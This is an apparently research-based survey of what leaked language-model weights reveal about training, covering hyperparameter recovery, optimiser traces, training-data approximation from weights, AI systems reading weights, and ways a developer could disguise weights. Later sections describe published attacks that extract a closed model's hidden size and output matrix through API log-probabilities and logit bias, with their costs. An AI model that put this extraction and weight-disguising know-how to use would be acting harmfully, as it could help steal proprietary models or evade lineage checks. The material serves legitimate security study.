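Meta's published settings for the largest LLaMA model imply about 350,000 steps at an average learning rate of 0.0000825, or 55% of the peak. With LLaMA's weight decay of 0.1, λΣη (the weight decay times the sum of the learning rates over all steps) is 2.9, so a weight without gradients would shrink to 5.6% of its starting size. Someone who measured this shrinkage could calculate the 2.9, but couldn't separate the learning rate from the number of steps, because a run with half the learning rate and twice as many steps would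 give the same number.

When the shrinkage is extreme, the starting norm hardly affects the estimate of λΣη. The unused embeddings in OLMoE have norms of about 3 × 10⁻¹². If they started with a norm of 1, λΣη was 26.5. A starting norm of 0.5 or 2 would change this by 0.7, less than 3%.

In principle, an investigator could combine the two calculations to find both the learning rate and the weight decay, but the first calculation is too unreliable to give a trustworthy result. The size of ordinary weights gives η/λ, and the shrinkage of unused weights gives λΣη. If the number of steps and the shape of the schedule are known, only one pair of values fits both. For LLaMA, the correct values, 0.0015 and 2.9, would give the peak learning rate of 0.00015 and the weight decay of 0.1. If u differed from the assumed value by a factor of five, the learning rate would be wrong by the same factor in one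 direction and the weight decay in the other.

Batch size doesn't appear in either formula. It affects the number of steps needed for a given amount of text, and perhaps u, but an investigator couldn't separate its effect from the other influences on them.

### Traces of Muon and Adam

All these calculations assume AdamW, so an investigator would first need to know which optimiser the developer used. This would be easy if the leak included the optimiser's saved values. Semenov and colleagues note that Adam keeps two running values for every weight, while some other optimisers keep only one. Developers usually leave these values out of published models, and without them the best clue is the distribution of singular values.

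Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, is now the main alternative to AdamW, and several companies have used it for leading models. It adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update's singular values are roughly equal. Because the final weights are largely the sum of many such updates, their singular values should also be more even than with AdamW.

A common measure of evenness is the stable rank. For singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, with σ₁ the largest, it is

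(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Four equal singular values give a stable rank of 4, while the values 4, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.19.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained the smallest GPT-2 model with each optimiser on the same data. The average stable rank was 114.7 with Muon and 65.8 with AdamW. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that the query, key and value matrices of another small language model had a higher stable rank with Muon throughout training. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) finds more even singular values with Muon on several other measures. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) also finds clearly different singular value distributions for the two optimisers in a LLaMA-type model with half a billion parameters.

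*How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) found the same difference outside language models, in every layer of a small network that classifies three-dimensional shapes. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), however, AdamW sharply reduced the stable rank of a small language model but not that of a small vision transformer, while Muon preserved it in both. A low stable rank is therefore stronger evidence of AdamW than a high one is of Muon.

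These comparisons used pairs of models that differed only in the optimiser, but an investigator would have only one model. A stable rank of 90, halfway between the two GPT-2 results, would mean little on its own, because stable rank also depends on the size of the matrices and probably on the length of training and the weight decay. The investigator could compare the model with published ones of similar shape whose optimisers are known, or train small copies of its architecture with each optimiser. Variants of Muon would complicate this. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), for example, tests versions that equalise only the largest or only the smaller singular values.

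If the developer did use Muon, the weights might put a limit on the weight decay. In the basic version, the largest singular value of each step is the learning rate η. If a matrix's largest singular value is at most 1/λ before a step, it is at most

(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ

after it. A matrix that starts below this limit can never exceed it, whatever the learning rate. An investigator who found a singular value of 20 could conclude that the weight decay was at most 0.05, unless the developer had rescaled Muon's steps.

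Post-training barely changes the singular values of the weight matrices, so this evidence would mostly concern pretraining. That makes it useful for studying a finished chatbot, because the developer may have fine-tuned it with a different optimiser.

An investigator could also fine-tune the leaked model with AdamW and with Muon, and see which makes it forget less. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their two GPT-2 models on mathematics, instructions and code, and in each case the optimiser used in pretraining gave the best balance between learning the new task and remembering the old data. AdamW also did better on Llama 2 7B, which Meta had pretrained with it. The researchers couldn't test the opposite case at that size because they had no suitable open model pretrained with Muon.

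## How much do the weights reveal about the training data?

The weights contain information about the training data, but researchers have extracted it only under favourable conditions. An investigator who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can find public text that changes the model in a similar way, although this text may not resemble the developer's data. Within a collection of closely related models, a program can identify the data mixture that produced each one. Neither method works on a single unfamiliar model, for which merge lists and embedding norms remain the best evidence in the files. AI systems can find real structure in the weights of small networks, but in tests so far their claims about the training data have mostly been guesses.

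### Finding text that matches a fine-tune

Fine-tuning data is the easiest training data to recover because there is so little of it. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, while its fine-tuning text may take up less than a gigabyte. Such a model has ample room to memorise its fine-tuning data, even though it may be too small to memorise all its pretraining data. Developers also often publish a model before and after fine-tuning without publishing the data, as DeepSeek did with its reasoning model R1 and the base model it started from.

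Researchers working on image networks have tried to reconstruct training images by adjusting an image in small steps until it fits the weights. This doesn't work for text, because a vocabulary contains nothing that is only slightly different from the word "cat". Morris and colleagues therefore search through existing documents. Their method, SELECT, has six steps:

1. Collect a large body of public text, the seed corpus.
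2. If the fine-tuned model sorts texts into categories, use it to label every document in the corpus.
3. Subtract the starting weights from the final weights. The difference is the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model.
4. Compute each document's gradient, which shows how training on that document would move the weights. Repeat this at several points on the straight line between the two sets of weights. These points stand in for the developer's intermediate checkpoints, which the investigator doesn't have.
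5. Keep only the gradient for the model's last layer, and compress it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients.
6. Choose documents one at a time. At each turn, add the one that brings the combined movement of all the chosen documents closest to the direction of fine-tuning.

The last step matters because the documents that are best individually may not form the best set. Suppose a model has only two weights and fine-tuning moved them in the direction (1, 1). The table shows how each of three documents would move them, and the cosine measures how well each movement matches that direction.

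| Documents | Movement | Cosine with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | 0.981 |
| B | (3, 1.9) | 0.976 |
| C | (1, 3) | 0.894 |
| A and B | (6, 3.9) | 0.978 |
| A and C | (4, 5) | 0.994 |

A and B are the best individual matches, but they are nearly the same, so adding B to A doesn't help. Adding C helps because it supplies what A lacks. The paper's formula sums dot products, which would favour A and B, so the program presumably compares angles, as in this example. When Morris and colleagues chose the documents with the best individual matches, the results were worse than with random documents.

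### How well the selected text works

To test SELECT, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. They then used it to select 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on them. None of the passages came from the real training data. The table shows how often the resulting models chose the right category.

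| Task | Categories | Random passages | SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBpedia (types of encyclopedia article) | 14 | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 2 | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

SELECT closed 64% of the gap between random passages and real data for AG News, 41% for DBpedia and 33% for IMDB. Random passages already do fairly well on AG News because the fine-tuned model labelled them, and its labels contain part of what it had learned, whatever the passages are about.

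In a second test, on ordinary text without categories, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on web pages from the MSMARCO dataset and measured perplexity, where lower is better. Training on random documents gave a perplexity of 3.3, SELECT gave 2.3 and the real data gave 2.0. For the one-billion-parameter version, SELECT gave 2.61 and choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, so comparing the two sets of weights added almost nothing.

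The selected documents were also hardly more similar to the real data than random ones. Morris and colleagues turned each text into a vector that represents its meaning, then measured the distance between the two sets of vectors. In the MSMARCO test, the distance was 1.329 for SELECT and 1.331 for random documents. For AG News, the distances were 1.07 and 1.11, while a separate check gave 0.685 for documents taken from the real training data. SELECT therefore finds text that has a similar effect on the model, which would help someone reproduce a fine-tune but is weak evidence about which text the developer used.

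The seed corpus might also contain the real documents. Morris and colleagues tested this case with corpora that were 10% to about 90% real documents. As the share rose, the selected set became more similar to the real data and trained better models. They suggest that an attacker could locate a developer's data this way. However, random selection would also pick more real documents as their share rose, and the researchers measured accuracy and distance, not how many of the selected documents were real.

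The choice of corpus can make a large difference. For AG News, selecting from short film reviews gave 36% accuracy, from Wikipedia 79%, and from AG News articles 82%. For all three tasks, the corpus from the task's own dataset worked best, so an investigator might try several corpora to find out what kind of text a developer used. But the differences can be small, as with DBpedia, where Wikipedia passages came within a percentage point of DBpedia's own text. The accuracies also come from each task's official test questions, which an investigator who doesn't know the task wouldn't have.

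SELECT assumes that the investigator knows the optimiser, which is hard to recover from a language model's weights, but a wrong guess does little harm. Morris and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three optimisers, one for the original fine-tune and one for retraining. Perplexity ranged from 1.97 to 2.73 with SELECT, compared with at least 3.39 for random documents.

### Using the method on a leak

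SELECT runs every document through the model, so it isn't static inspection. A bigger obstacle is that it needs the starting weights. Meta trained the first LLaMA models from random weights that it hasn't published, and OpenAI hasn't released the version of gpt-oss from before its reasoning training.

Miqu looks more promising because its starting point, Llama 2 70B, is public. But Mistral trained Miqu far more extensively than Morris and colleagues trained their models, which they trained on 10,000 short texts, three times each. SELECT relies on gradients along a straight line between the starting and final weights, and a long training run is less likely to have stayed near that line.

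The leaked Miqu files are also compressed, which adds error to every weight. Bin Adil and Aamir's comparisons showed that this error can be larger than the change from fine-tuning. Some of it would cancel out over millions of weights, but Morris and colleagues didn't test compressed models.

### Three hundred models with known data

Pretraining data are harder to study because outsiders rarely know what a developer used. Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *A Night at the LLM Zoo* by training 300 GPT-2 models themselves, 100 at each of three sizes (51, 124 and 355 million parameters). Models of the same size differ only in their random seed and in the mixture of five kinds of text they were trained on (educational web pages, Python code, mathematics, books and French web pages).

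Training 300 models from scratch would have taken a lot of compute, so for each size, Biggs and colleagues trained one model, the trunk, for the first 85% of the steps. They then made 100 copies and trained each separately for the remaining 15%. For the largest size, this meant 46,021 shared steps and 8,121 separate ones. In this last stage, twenty of the copies trained on a single kind of text, with four copies for each kind, and the other eighty each trained on a different blend.

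The pure mixtures allow a simple test of how much the data affect the weights. If the data matter, the four copies trained on Python should be close to one another and far from the four trained on French. The share of variance that the mixture explains is

S_between / (S_between + S_within)

S_within is the sum of the squared distances between each model and the average of its group of four. S_between is the sum of the squared distances between each group's average and the overall average, counting each group four times. Chance differences between copies also push the group averages apart, which makes the between-group share slightly too high, so Biggs and colleagues calculate a corrected version.

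| Parameters | Whole model | Whole model, corrected | Layers without embeddings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| 124 million | 92% | 90% | 84% |
| 355 million | 87% | 82% | 76% |

The mixture explains more than 85% of the variance at every size before the correction. That share falls as the models grow, especially outside the embeddings. The decline outside the embeddings matters for large models because embeddings make up 15% of the parameters in the 355-million-parameter models but only 1% in gpt-oss-120b.

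These figures also come from the most extreme comparison possible, between models whose last stage of training used a single kind of data, such as only French or only Python. Commercial developers use blends. Biggs and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a model's weights from its mixture, then tested it on models trained on blends they had left out of the fitting. The formula explained only 22% to 34% of the variance between those models. The rest could be due to the random seed or to effects of the mixture that the formula was too simple to capture.

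### From weights back to the mixture

The zoo's main purpose was to generate weights for a requested mixture without training. The generated models' perplexities differed by 4% to 5% from those of real models with the same mixture, compared with about 1% between two real models with the same mixture.

Biggs and colleagues also use the generator to identify a model's training mixture from its weights. They compress the weights to 50 numbers, and the generator estimates how probable those numbers are under a given mixture. They then choose whichever of the zoo's 85 mixtures makes the numbers most probable. This was right for 94% to 97% of held-out models, compared with 1.2% for guessing.

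However, the method depends on the shared trunk. All the copies of one size inherited the same arrangement of neurons, so numbers at the same position in different copies correspond to each other. A model from another training run wouldn't share this arrangement, so compressing it with the zoo's method would give 50 meaningless numbers. The compression was also fitted to all 100 models, including those the generator later had to identify, which Biggs and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

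The zoo also provides no evidence about the first 85% of training, because that part was the same for every model. In a pilot study with 12 small models per setting, Biggs and colleagues varied the length of the stage in which the models trained separately. Models with different mixtures were 4.1 times as far apart as models with the same mixture when this stage was 15% of training, but only 2.9 times as far apart when it was 60%. The longer the models trained separately, the less clearly the mixture stood out from random variation. It would presumably stand out even less between models with nothing in common.

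An unknown model may also differ from the zoo in its learning rate, batch size and number of steps, all of which Biggs and colleagues held constant. Ding's experiments showed that a higher learning rate can look like different data in its effect on the weights. Even within the zoo, the program only had to choose from a list that contained the correct mixture, and a developer's real mixture is unlikely to be on any such list.

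The method might work for an investigator who had both the final model and a late checkpoint from the developer's own run. The investigator could continue training from that checkpoint on many different data mixtures and see which result came closest to the final model. Training a hundred copies for 15% of a run each would take as much compute as fifteen full runs. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 32 million H100 hours.

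Earlier classifiers recognised image datasets without a shared trunk, but only datasets from their own collection of thousands of tiny networks.

Running an unknown model on samples of each kind of text would take fewer resources. In the trend Biggs and colleagues fitted for their largest models, going from no French to only French in the last stage of training lowered perplexity on French text by 59%, and the equivalent change for books lowered it by 37%. But a model's perplexity on French also depends on its size and how long it trained, so an investigator would still need comparable models with known training data.

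### AI systems that read weights

A different approach, which anyone can use, is to give a network's weights to a general-purpose AI system and ask it questions in plain language. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT tried this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises their results and reports similar tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Neither system could run the networks in the tests below.

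| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which game does this network play? | 4 of 4 | 14 of 20 |
| Which shape does this image generator draw? | 3 of 3 | 9 of 15 |
| What kind of text did this language model train on? | 6 of 6 | 5 of 15 |
| Which attention heads copy earlier text? | Exact for 3 of 3 models | Main copying head included in 15 of 15 |
| Which of these two models is sycophantic? | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

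The table doesn't compare the two systems fairly, because Kundu trained new networks and changed some of the tasks. But Kundu's results are stronger evidence about what an AI system can read from weights. The MIT researchers made only a few attempts at each question and reported no controls. Kundu repeated the questions, wrote the grading rules beforehand and included ten untrained networks to check whether Claude would invent a purpose for them. Claude correctly identified all ten as untrained.

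### Structure that Claude found

Claude did best when the answer was in the weights. In one test, Kundu trained three small language models, each with four layers, 24 attention heads and about seven million parameters in those layers. Each had one strong copying head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current character and uses the character that followed it to predict the next one. Kundu found these heads by running the models on random text repeated twice.

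Claude had only the weights of the four layers, without the embeddings or the output matrix. It was allowed to multiply weight matrices in Python, but not to run any part of the model on any input. It used the products to work out where each head would attend and what that head would pass on. Claude named the copying head in all 15 runs. It often named a few other heads too, but in every run, each head it named copied more strongly than any head it left out.

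The sycophancy test used larger models, with 270 million parameters. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of Google's Gemma 3 models on the same questions, each of which included an answer suggested by the user. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly, and the other learned to repeat the suggestion. Claude calculated how strongly each attention head would copy answer labels such as A or B, and picked the sycophantic model in all six runs.

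This is the clearest case of an AI system learning something about training data from weights, because the two models differed only in the answers they were trained on. But Claude had only two options, and both runs on each pair pointed to the same head. If the two runs count as one result, Claude was right on all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Kundu also gave Claude the vocabulary and the embeddings, so it could tell which tokens were answer labels. GPT-6 Astra may not have had these when it failed at the same task.

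### Answers that came from prior knowledge

Kundu had trained one of the same three small language models on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese written in Latin letters. Asked what kind of text each had trained on, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, so it was right only for the English model. Claude had found that the Python model used about 75 to 100 independent directions to represent characters, while the other two used 26 to 38. This was a useful clue, because code uses many more symbols, but Claude explained it away.

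The networks that play Atari games fall in between. Each takes in the 128 bytes of the console's memory and chooses among 18 actions, so they all have the same shape. Claude identified the bytes with the largest weights, then matched them to memory maps it recalled from published research. It named Pong and Freeway in five out of five attempts and Breakout in four. For Ms. Pac-Man it also found the important bytes, but it couldn't recall a map that fitted them and never named the game. Naming a game usually required outside knowledge as well as reading the weights.

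A flaw in another test shows how much Claude relied on a network's shape. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and added unused inputs and outputs to give them all the same shape. That shape happened to match a well-known task called LunarLander, which Claude gave as the answer in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu then changed the shape, but the new one happened to match a different benchmark, which Claude named in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven, Claude noticed the unused inputs and named the right task every time. The weights therefore did contain the answer, but Claude usually named a familiar task that matched the shape before finding it.

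Claude made similar mistakes with the image generators. It described every network that draws circles as a generator of handwritten digits, which are common training data for small image networks. One of the nine answers marked correct in the table is one of these mistakes. It met the grading rule because the description mentioned a ring.

Ahmed (2026) tested this directly in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers, with about 125,000 parameters, as text and without tools. It named CIFAR-10, a very common dataset, with 90% and 92% confidence for two networks trained on it, but it also gave that answer for all three networks trained on photos of fast food. Both datasets have ten categories, and Ahmed had resized all the images to 32 × 32 pixels, so the networks' inputs and outputs are the same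 size.

Ahmed then changed the order of a CIFAR-10 network's outputs, which doesn't affect what the network has learned. CIFAR-10 has four categories of vehicle and six of animal, and the output weights separate the two groups. Claude found the group of four in its new position, but it named the categories according to the dataset's usual order. It labeled automobiles and trucks as deer and horses, and its interpretations of all nine pairs of categories were wrong. If it had followed the visual features through the network, the new order shouldn't have mattered.

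In another test, Ahmed scrambled the values within each of the network's tensors, which reduced its accuracy to below chance. Claude still named CIFAR-10, though with only 45% confidence, and didn't notice the scrambling. Claude's most striking error was on a network trained on satellite images, which had an accuracy of 99.6%. Claude decided that the network classified photos of animals and labelled the output for trees "frog", partly because a green feature increased that output.

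Claude read some facts about the data correctly. For a network trained on photos of cats and dogs, it estimated the correlation between the red and green values of the pixels at 0.93 to 0.95. The true value was 0.932, though Claude named the wrong dataset in the same answer. It also worked out that Ahmed had stopped some networks after about three training steps. It inferred this from a running average that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its value at each step, which leaves about 0.9³ = 0.729 after three steps. Language models that use RMSNorm don't store such averages.

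### What this means for larger models

Ahmed concludes that a correct dataset name is weak evidence that an AI system has understood the weights, because the system may have guessed the dataset from the network's shape. Kundu's results support this, but prior knowledge doesn't easily explain GPT-6 Astra's success with language models. It correctly identified Python, English and romanised Japanese in both attempts at each. Always answering "English" would have been right in only two of the six attempts. Its prompts may have contained some hint, or it may be better at this than Claude Opus 5.5. Neither Kundu nor Ahmed tested GPT-6 Astra.

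Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, and Claude had no calculator, so it could hardly have traced 125,000 weights through every layer. Specially trained language models may do better. Ahmed mentions one project in which models fine-tuned to read raw weights simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy, and another that trained models to describe how fine-tuning had changed a network's weights.

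A leaked language model would be easier to interpret than these networks in one respect, because its files usually include the tokenizer, which shows what text each row of the embedding matrix stands for. Claude had no such labels when it answered "English" 15 times, but it had them when it picked out the sycophantic models.

Size is the larger problem. Kundu found that printing weights as text takes at least 2.6 tokens per weight, so gpt-oss-120b would take about 300 billion tokens. An AI system would have to analyse such a model by writing programs, as Claude did for the language models in Kundu's tests. The largest of those models had less than 1% as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b.

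## What do weights leave out, and can a developer hide the rest?

Someone with leaked weights has only the final checkpoint, which shows where training ended but not how the model got there. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a log that would let an auditor repeat a training run step by step. The log contains intermediate checkpoints, the data used for each update and the update rule, including its hyperparameters.

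| Missing from the files | What it consists of | Closest trace in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the data | Which texts went into each update | None known |
| Learning-rate schedule | The learning rate at every step | Shrinkage of unused embeddings, which depends on the sum of the rates |
| Filtering code | Rules and classifiers that removed text | Tokens that the model barely learned |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks and graders | Problems, and the programs or models that scored the answers | Perhaps the large embeddings of reasoning words |
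| Failed experiments | Designs and settings that the developer tried and dropped | None |
| Software for large runs | Code that spreads the work over many chips and keeps it stable | None known |

Failed experiments can cost far more than the run that worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure excluded earlier research and tests of other designs. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The gap shows how little of a developer's spending a final run may account for, though it doesn't measure the cost of failed experiments, because the hardware served other projects too.

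The weights don't reveal the software used to train them because it makes the calculation possible without changing its result. For example, the Adam optimizer keeps two running values for each weight. At 32 bits per value, these would take up 935 gigabytes for a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, more than eleven 80-gigabyte chips can hold, so developers split them among many chips. They also save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. Other methods, such as gradient clipping, do affect the weights. Clipping shrinks unusually large updates before they can disrupt training, but no known test recovers the clipping limit from a finished model.

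The order of the training data can greatly affect what a model learns. Thudi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker who controlled only the order could slow training, stop it, or teach a model behaviour that the dataset didn't contain.

### Different recipes, indistinguishable weights

A data filter affects the weights only through the documents it keeps. If two filters with different code keep the same documents, and everything else about the run is the same, the final weights will be the same. This is also true of graders in reinforcement learning. One grader might run a model's program against tests, while another might ask a second language model to read it. If both gave every answer the same score, no one could tell from the weights which one the developer used.

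Different data can also have the same effect. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y as w·x. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the weight to

w − η(wx − y)x

The table starts from w = 0.

| Learning rate η | x | y | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Thudi and colleagues showed that this also works for standard neural networks. They studied the case where a developer who must delete a user's data from a model could instead leave the model unchanged and forge a training log in which other data replace the user's. For each original update, the researchers drew many random batches of data and kept the one that best reproduced it. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) reports errors as small as 10⁻⁶ and concludes that different datasets can produce the same path through training.

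Such substitutes are very rare, though. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of possible data would reproduce an update to within a tolerance ε. In the example above, the substitutes for a learning rate of 0.1 lie in a narrow strip where x times y is close to 2, and halving the tolerance roughly halves the strip's area. For more complex models, the volume is at most proportional to

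ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in a data point and r counts the directions in which changing the data hardly affects the update. If d − r is 100, a tolerance ten times stricter makes this limit 10⁵⁰ times smaller. Two ordinary training runs on different data are therefore very unlikely to end with the same weights by accident.

This rarity doesn't help an investigator much. It means the weights could in principle confirm a complete recipe, much as a checksum can confirm a file without revealing its contents, but the investigator would have to guess the whole recipe and repeat the entire training run. Even the right guess might not reproduce the weights exactly. Dixit and colleagues cite research showing that tiny rounding errors grow during training.

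In practice, investigators test for individual settings, some of which leave traces in the weights. The Muon optimizer, for example, tends to produce more even singular values. Such traces rule out some recipes but leave many others possible. The typical size of the weights reveals at best the ratio of learning rate to weight decay, which many pairs of settings share. The many-to-one argument therefore holds for whole recipes, and exactly for the code of filters and graders, but it doesn't mean that weights reveal nothing about training.

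### Disguising the weights

A developer can remove a file's metadata and replace its tensor names with random strings in seconds. Changing the weights without changing the model's output takes only slightly more work. The next table shows a block with two neurons that both receive the inputs 1 and 2. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its input weights, adds the products, replaces a negative sum with zero, and multiplies the result by its output weight.

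| Version | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | in (1, 2), out 3 | in (4, −1), out 5 | 5 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 25 |
| Neurons swapped | in (4, −1), out 5 | in (1, 2), out 3 | 2 × 5 + 5 × 3 = 25 |
| Swapped and rescaled | in (40, −10), out 0.5 | in (0.1, 0.2), out 30 | 20 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 |

The three versions give the same output for every input. Rescaling works because multiplying a neuron's input weights by ten multiplies its result by ten, and dividing its output weight by ten cancels the change. Most recent models use a three-matrix block in which the gate's function doesn't scale proportionally, but a developer can still rescale the matrix parallel to the gate.

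A developer can also rotate an attention head's queries and keys together without changing their dot products. For example, the query (1, 0) and the key (3, 4) have a dot product of 3. Turning both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−4, 3), whose dot product is still 3. According to the thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), rotary position embedding limits this change to rotations within each pair of numbers, along with rescaling. The value and output matrices have no such restriction. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) describes how to multiply a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the output matrix.

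Researchers have tried these disguises on real models to test their own detection methods. In *SELF* (2025), reordering substantially altered the query and key matrices but changed the model's output scores by only about 0.00008.

Rotation, like reordering, defeats number-by-number comparisons of two models. A lineage test in *FNF* (2026) instead compares how models respond to inputs, and it still identified related models after both reordering and rescaling.

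Rescaling distorts estimates of training settings more severely. If a developer doubled a value matrix and halved the matching output matrix, the estimated ratio of learning rate to weight decay would be four times too high for the value matrix and four times too low for the output matrix. A developer could also set every normalisation scale to 1 and multiply the old scales into the matrices that follow. That would remove the kind of evidence at the centre of the dispute over Solar Open, although scales that all equal 1 would look suspicious.

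The relative lengths of the token embeddings are harder to disguise. The model adds the output of later blocks to a token's embedding, so making one embedding longer would change how the model processes that token. But a developer could overwrite the embeddings of reserved tokens, which never occur in normal text, with ordinary-looking numbers. This would hide what those embeddings reveal about the starting weights and weight decay.

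The same freedom can help a developer trace a leak. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* proposes giving each recipient a differently transformed copy, so that a leaked file identifies whoever received it. Just ten neurons can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. Recipients who compared or combined their copies might be able to remove the mark, which the thesis treats as a separate threat.

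### Why the architecture stays visible

None of these disguises hides the architecture from someone who can run the model on their own computer. The software needs the size of every matrix, the order of the operations and settings such as the number of active experts. Anyone with the weights and working code can follow the calculation line by line. A thief without the code would have to work out the settings that tensor shapes don't show, but the developer can't make those settings impossible to find without also making the model unusable for its own staff and partners.

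A developer could add decoys, such as neurons with output weights of zero or experts that the router never picks. These would make the model look larger than it is, but an investigator could delete them and see that the output stayed the same. The developer could also merge matrices to obscure how they originally wrote the model, but the merged version would still show a working design.

The design shown by the weights may differ slightly from the one the developer trained. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, adds no tensors to the weights. A developer can also delete layers that only helped with training, such as an add-on for predicting several tokens ahead, before saving the model for use.

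### What paying customers could learn

Customers of a closed model don't have its files, but some have worked out part of its architecture through its API, the interface other programs use to send it text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the hidden sizes of five OpenAI models and, for two of them, nearly the whole output matrix.

The method relies on the last step of the model, which multiplies a vector of length h, the hidden size, by the output matrix to get a score for every token. Suppose h is 1 and the output matrix is the single column (1, 2, −3). A hidden value of 2 gives the scores (2, 4, −6), and a value of 5 gives (5, 10, −15). Every possible set of scores is a multiple of (1, 2, −3). With a hidden size of 2,048, every set of scores is a combination of the same 2,048 independent sets, even if the vocabulary has 100,000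 tokens. An attacker can therefore estimate the hidden size by sending many different prompts and counting the independent sets of scores that come back. For an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the count stopped rising at almost exactly that number.

OpenAI's API didn't return all the scores. It gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias B to the scores of tokens they chose. The attackers used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to the token R that was already most likely. If y is a reported log-probability and z a score without the bias, then for each of the four tokens

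z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Repeating this for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the hidden size takes fewer, because the attacker needs scores for just over h tokens.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
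| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five sizes but asked the researchers not to publish those of the gpt-3.5 models. With OpenAI's agreement, the researchers extracted the output matrices of ada and babbage and later deleted the data. The scores don't determine the model's internal coordinates, so the researchers recovered each matrix only as multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. They saw no obvious way to extract earlier layers.

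Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently and did publish a figure for gpt-3.5-turbo, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their count levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, since developers often choose powers of two and a few hundred faulty responses would have raised the count. The argument from powers of two is weak, because babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536 and gpt-oss has 2,880. A hidden size of 4,608, which is 36 × 128, would fit the measurement without any faulty responses.

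After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One of the researchers' suggestions was to stop customers from combining logit bias with log-probabilities, because attacks that used both were ten times cheaper. Attacks are still possible without log-probabilities, but they cost more. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the outputs of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $500 with log-probabilities and $16,000 without. Removing logit bias would stop every method they knew of, but customers use it legitimately, for example to block unwanted words.

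A provider can also mislead the attacker. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the output matrix of the smallest GPT-2 model and fed them random noise, which made the model's hidden size look like 1,024 instead of 768. Someone with the weight files would notice this immediately because the rest of the network would still be 768 wide.

### How much is a disclosed design worth to a rival?

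Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing a model's hidden size does not help a competitor improve its own model. Leaked weights reveal much more than hidden size, but even a full architecture may be worth little. Developers of open models publish similar designs, as Meta did with LLaMA before its weights leaked. Brundage also points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that people move between companies all the time and take secrets with them.

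The weights are also worth so much that the design may hardly matter by comparison. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo estimated that a thief saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars by taking a finished model, and that running it costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the weights file.

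Others also consider designs and methods highly valuable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that many of the industry's algorithmic secrets were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that America could lose its lead in AI through the theft of algorithmic secrets as well as weights.

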